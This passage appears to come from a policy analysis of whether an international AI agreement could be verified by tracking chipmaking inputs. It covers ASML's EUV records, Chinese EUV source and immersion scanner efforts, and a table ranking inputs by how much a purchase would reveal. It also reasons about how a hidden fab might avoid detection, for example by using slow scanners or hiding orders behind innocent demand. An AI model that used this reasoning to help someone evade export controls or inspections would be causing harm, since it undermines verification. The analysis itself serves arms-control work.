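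ASML also circulated a document in Washington that listed 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. According to the document, customers could not move a machine without ASML's help, and ASML would automatically detect any loss of connection. Because ASML is itself under suspicion, this would be good evidence only if an outside inspector could confirm it. The 26 decommissioned machines presumably send no data, so somebody would have to check them in person.

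Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* argues that smuggling an EUV machine would be practically impossible, because it weighs 180 tons and takes several aircraft to transport. It also argues that nobody could build one from spare parts or by reverse engineering. The smuggling argument is convincing for a complete machine. The argument about building one is harder to accept, because the Shenzhen team reportedly combined used parts with Chinese ones, and nobody outside knows how far that approach can go. Based on the public evidence, China seems likely to have a domestic prototype rather than a stolen ASML scanner.

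### When a single maker stops being the only one

An input with a single maker is easy to account for because that company has a record of every sale. The record is no longer complete once a second company starts making the input or used parts come onto the market.

Several efforts to make EUV light sources are now under way in China. Commercial scanners need sources with hundreds of watts of EUV power. The start-up Langdao Silex, which some outlets call Landau Flint, showed a prototype in autumn 2026. It claims more than 15 watts of EUV power and over 100 hours of continuous operation, and expects volume production to take three to five years (ixbt.com's *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026)). SMIC's investment arm is among its backers.

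In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, materials scientist Ahn Jin-ho, suspects that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that export controls are futile. He notes that, as far as he knows, an earlier Chinese claim about a deep-ultraviolet scanner has not led to mass production.

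They are judging the machines by commercial standards, but a hidden fab could tolerate much slower ones. If a scanner with a 500-watt source prints 230 wafers an hour and speed falls in proportion to power, one with a 15-watt source would print about seven. The reference fab would then need about 23 scanners for its EUV layers. With 100-watt sources it would need three or four, which a determined government could perhaps afford. This calculation assumes optics as good as ASML's. Poor mirrors blur the pattern, and running the machine for longer would not sharpen it.

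Early Chinese EUV sources can also create ordinary demand for inputs that had none before. The head of another start-up, EUVIC Optics, says that its prototype is already suitable for inspecting chips for defects and developing resists (ixbt.com's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026)). If Chinese laboratories bought sources for this work, an order for EUV mirrors or resist would have an innocent explanation. An order for a few dozen mask blanks might then go unnoticed, though production quantities of resist would still stand out.

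Domestic production of immersion scanners is further along. Aishengna, the state-owned company that plans to make 20 of them in 2027, had begun mass production by July 2026, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). Deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were expected that year, though the machines still needed testing. The company was founded in August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan, but it had no website and had disclosed nothing about its operations.

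Export controls seem to have encouraged Chinese work on lithography. The researcher Sanne van der Lugt told Reuters that the controls had created "a business case for Chinese lithography" (Sterling). An AI agreement that relied on ASML's records would give a state a similar reason to build its own machines, unless the agreement also required toolmakers in every member state to declare what they make. The agreement would also need to cover large spare parts and decommissioned scanners. The secret work in Shenzhen became public because people talked to a reporter, and no public account suggests that anyone found it by tracking purchases.

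### Ranking the inputs

The table ranks the inputs by how much an unexplained purchase would reveal in a country like China, which has 7 nm production but no declared EUV fab. In Taiwan or South Korea, the EUV materials would rank much lower unless inspectors kept accounts for each plant. "Strength" means how much a purchase reveals if inspectors find it. Finding no purchase proves little wherever the fab has another route.

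| Input | Remaining buyers | Route that avoids it | Source of supply | Strength as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. EUV scanner or its projection mirrors | Advanced logic, DRAM, research | 7 nm on immersion scanners | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss; Chinese prototypes | Very strong for advanced chips |
| 2. EUV mask blanks | Advanced logic, DRAM, research | 7 nm on immersion scanners | Hoya and AGC | Very strong, but the fab needs only a few dozen |
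| 3. EUV resist in production quantities | Advanced logic, DRAM | 7 nm on immersion scanners | Mostly Japanese companies | Strong |
| 4. Selective silicon-germanium etcher | Logic of the 3 nm class and finer, memory research | Transistors with fins | Mostly US and Japanese toolmakers | Strong, but only for the newest logic |
| 5. EUV pellicles | Advanced logic, DRAM | Immersion, or EUV with frequent mask inspection | A few companies | Strong if found, but easy to avoid |
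| 6. Immersion scanner | 28 nm logic, memory | EUV for the finest layers | ASML, Nikon, Aishengna | Moderate; stronger if one plant has too many |
| 7. Cobalt precursors | Logic from about 20 nm down | Tungsten contacts, other wire linings | Specialist chemical companies | Moderate at best |
| 8. Molybdenum and ruthenium precursors | Flash memory, the newest logic | Tungsten, older wire linings | Specialist chemical companies | Weak |
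| 9. Spacer-film precursors | DRAM, flash, 14 nm logic | EUV, for many layers | Many chemical companies | Weak |
| 10. Germane | Mature logic, radio chips, some solar cells | Slower transistors | Several countries, including China | Very weak |
| 11. Hafnium and zirconium precursors | 28 nm logic, DRAM | No practical one for hafnium at 7 nm; zirconium is optional | Several countries | Very weak |
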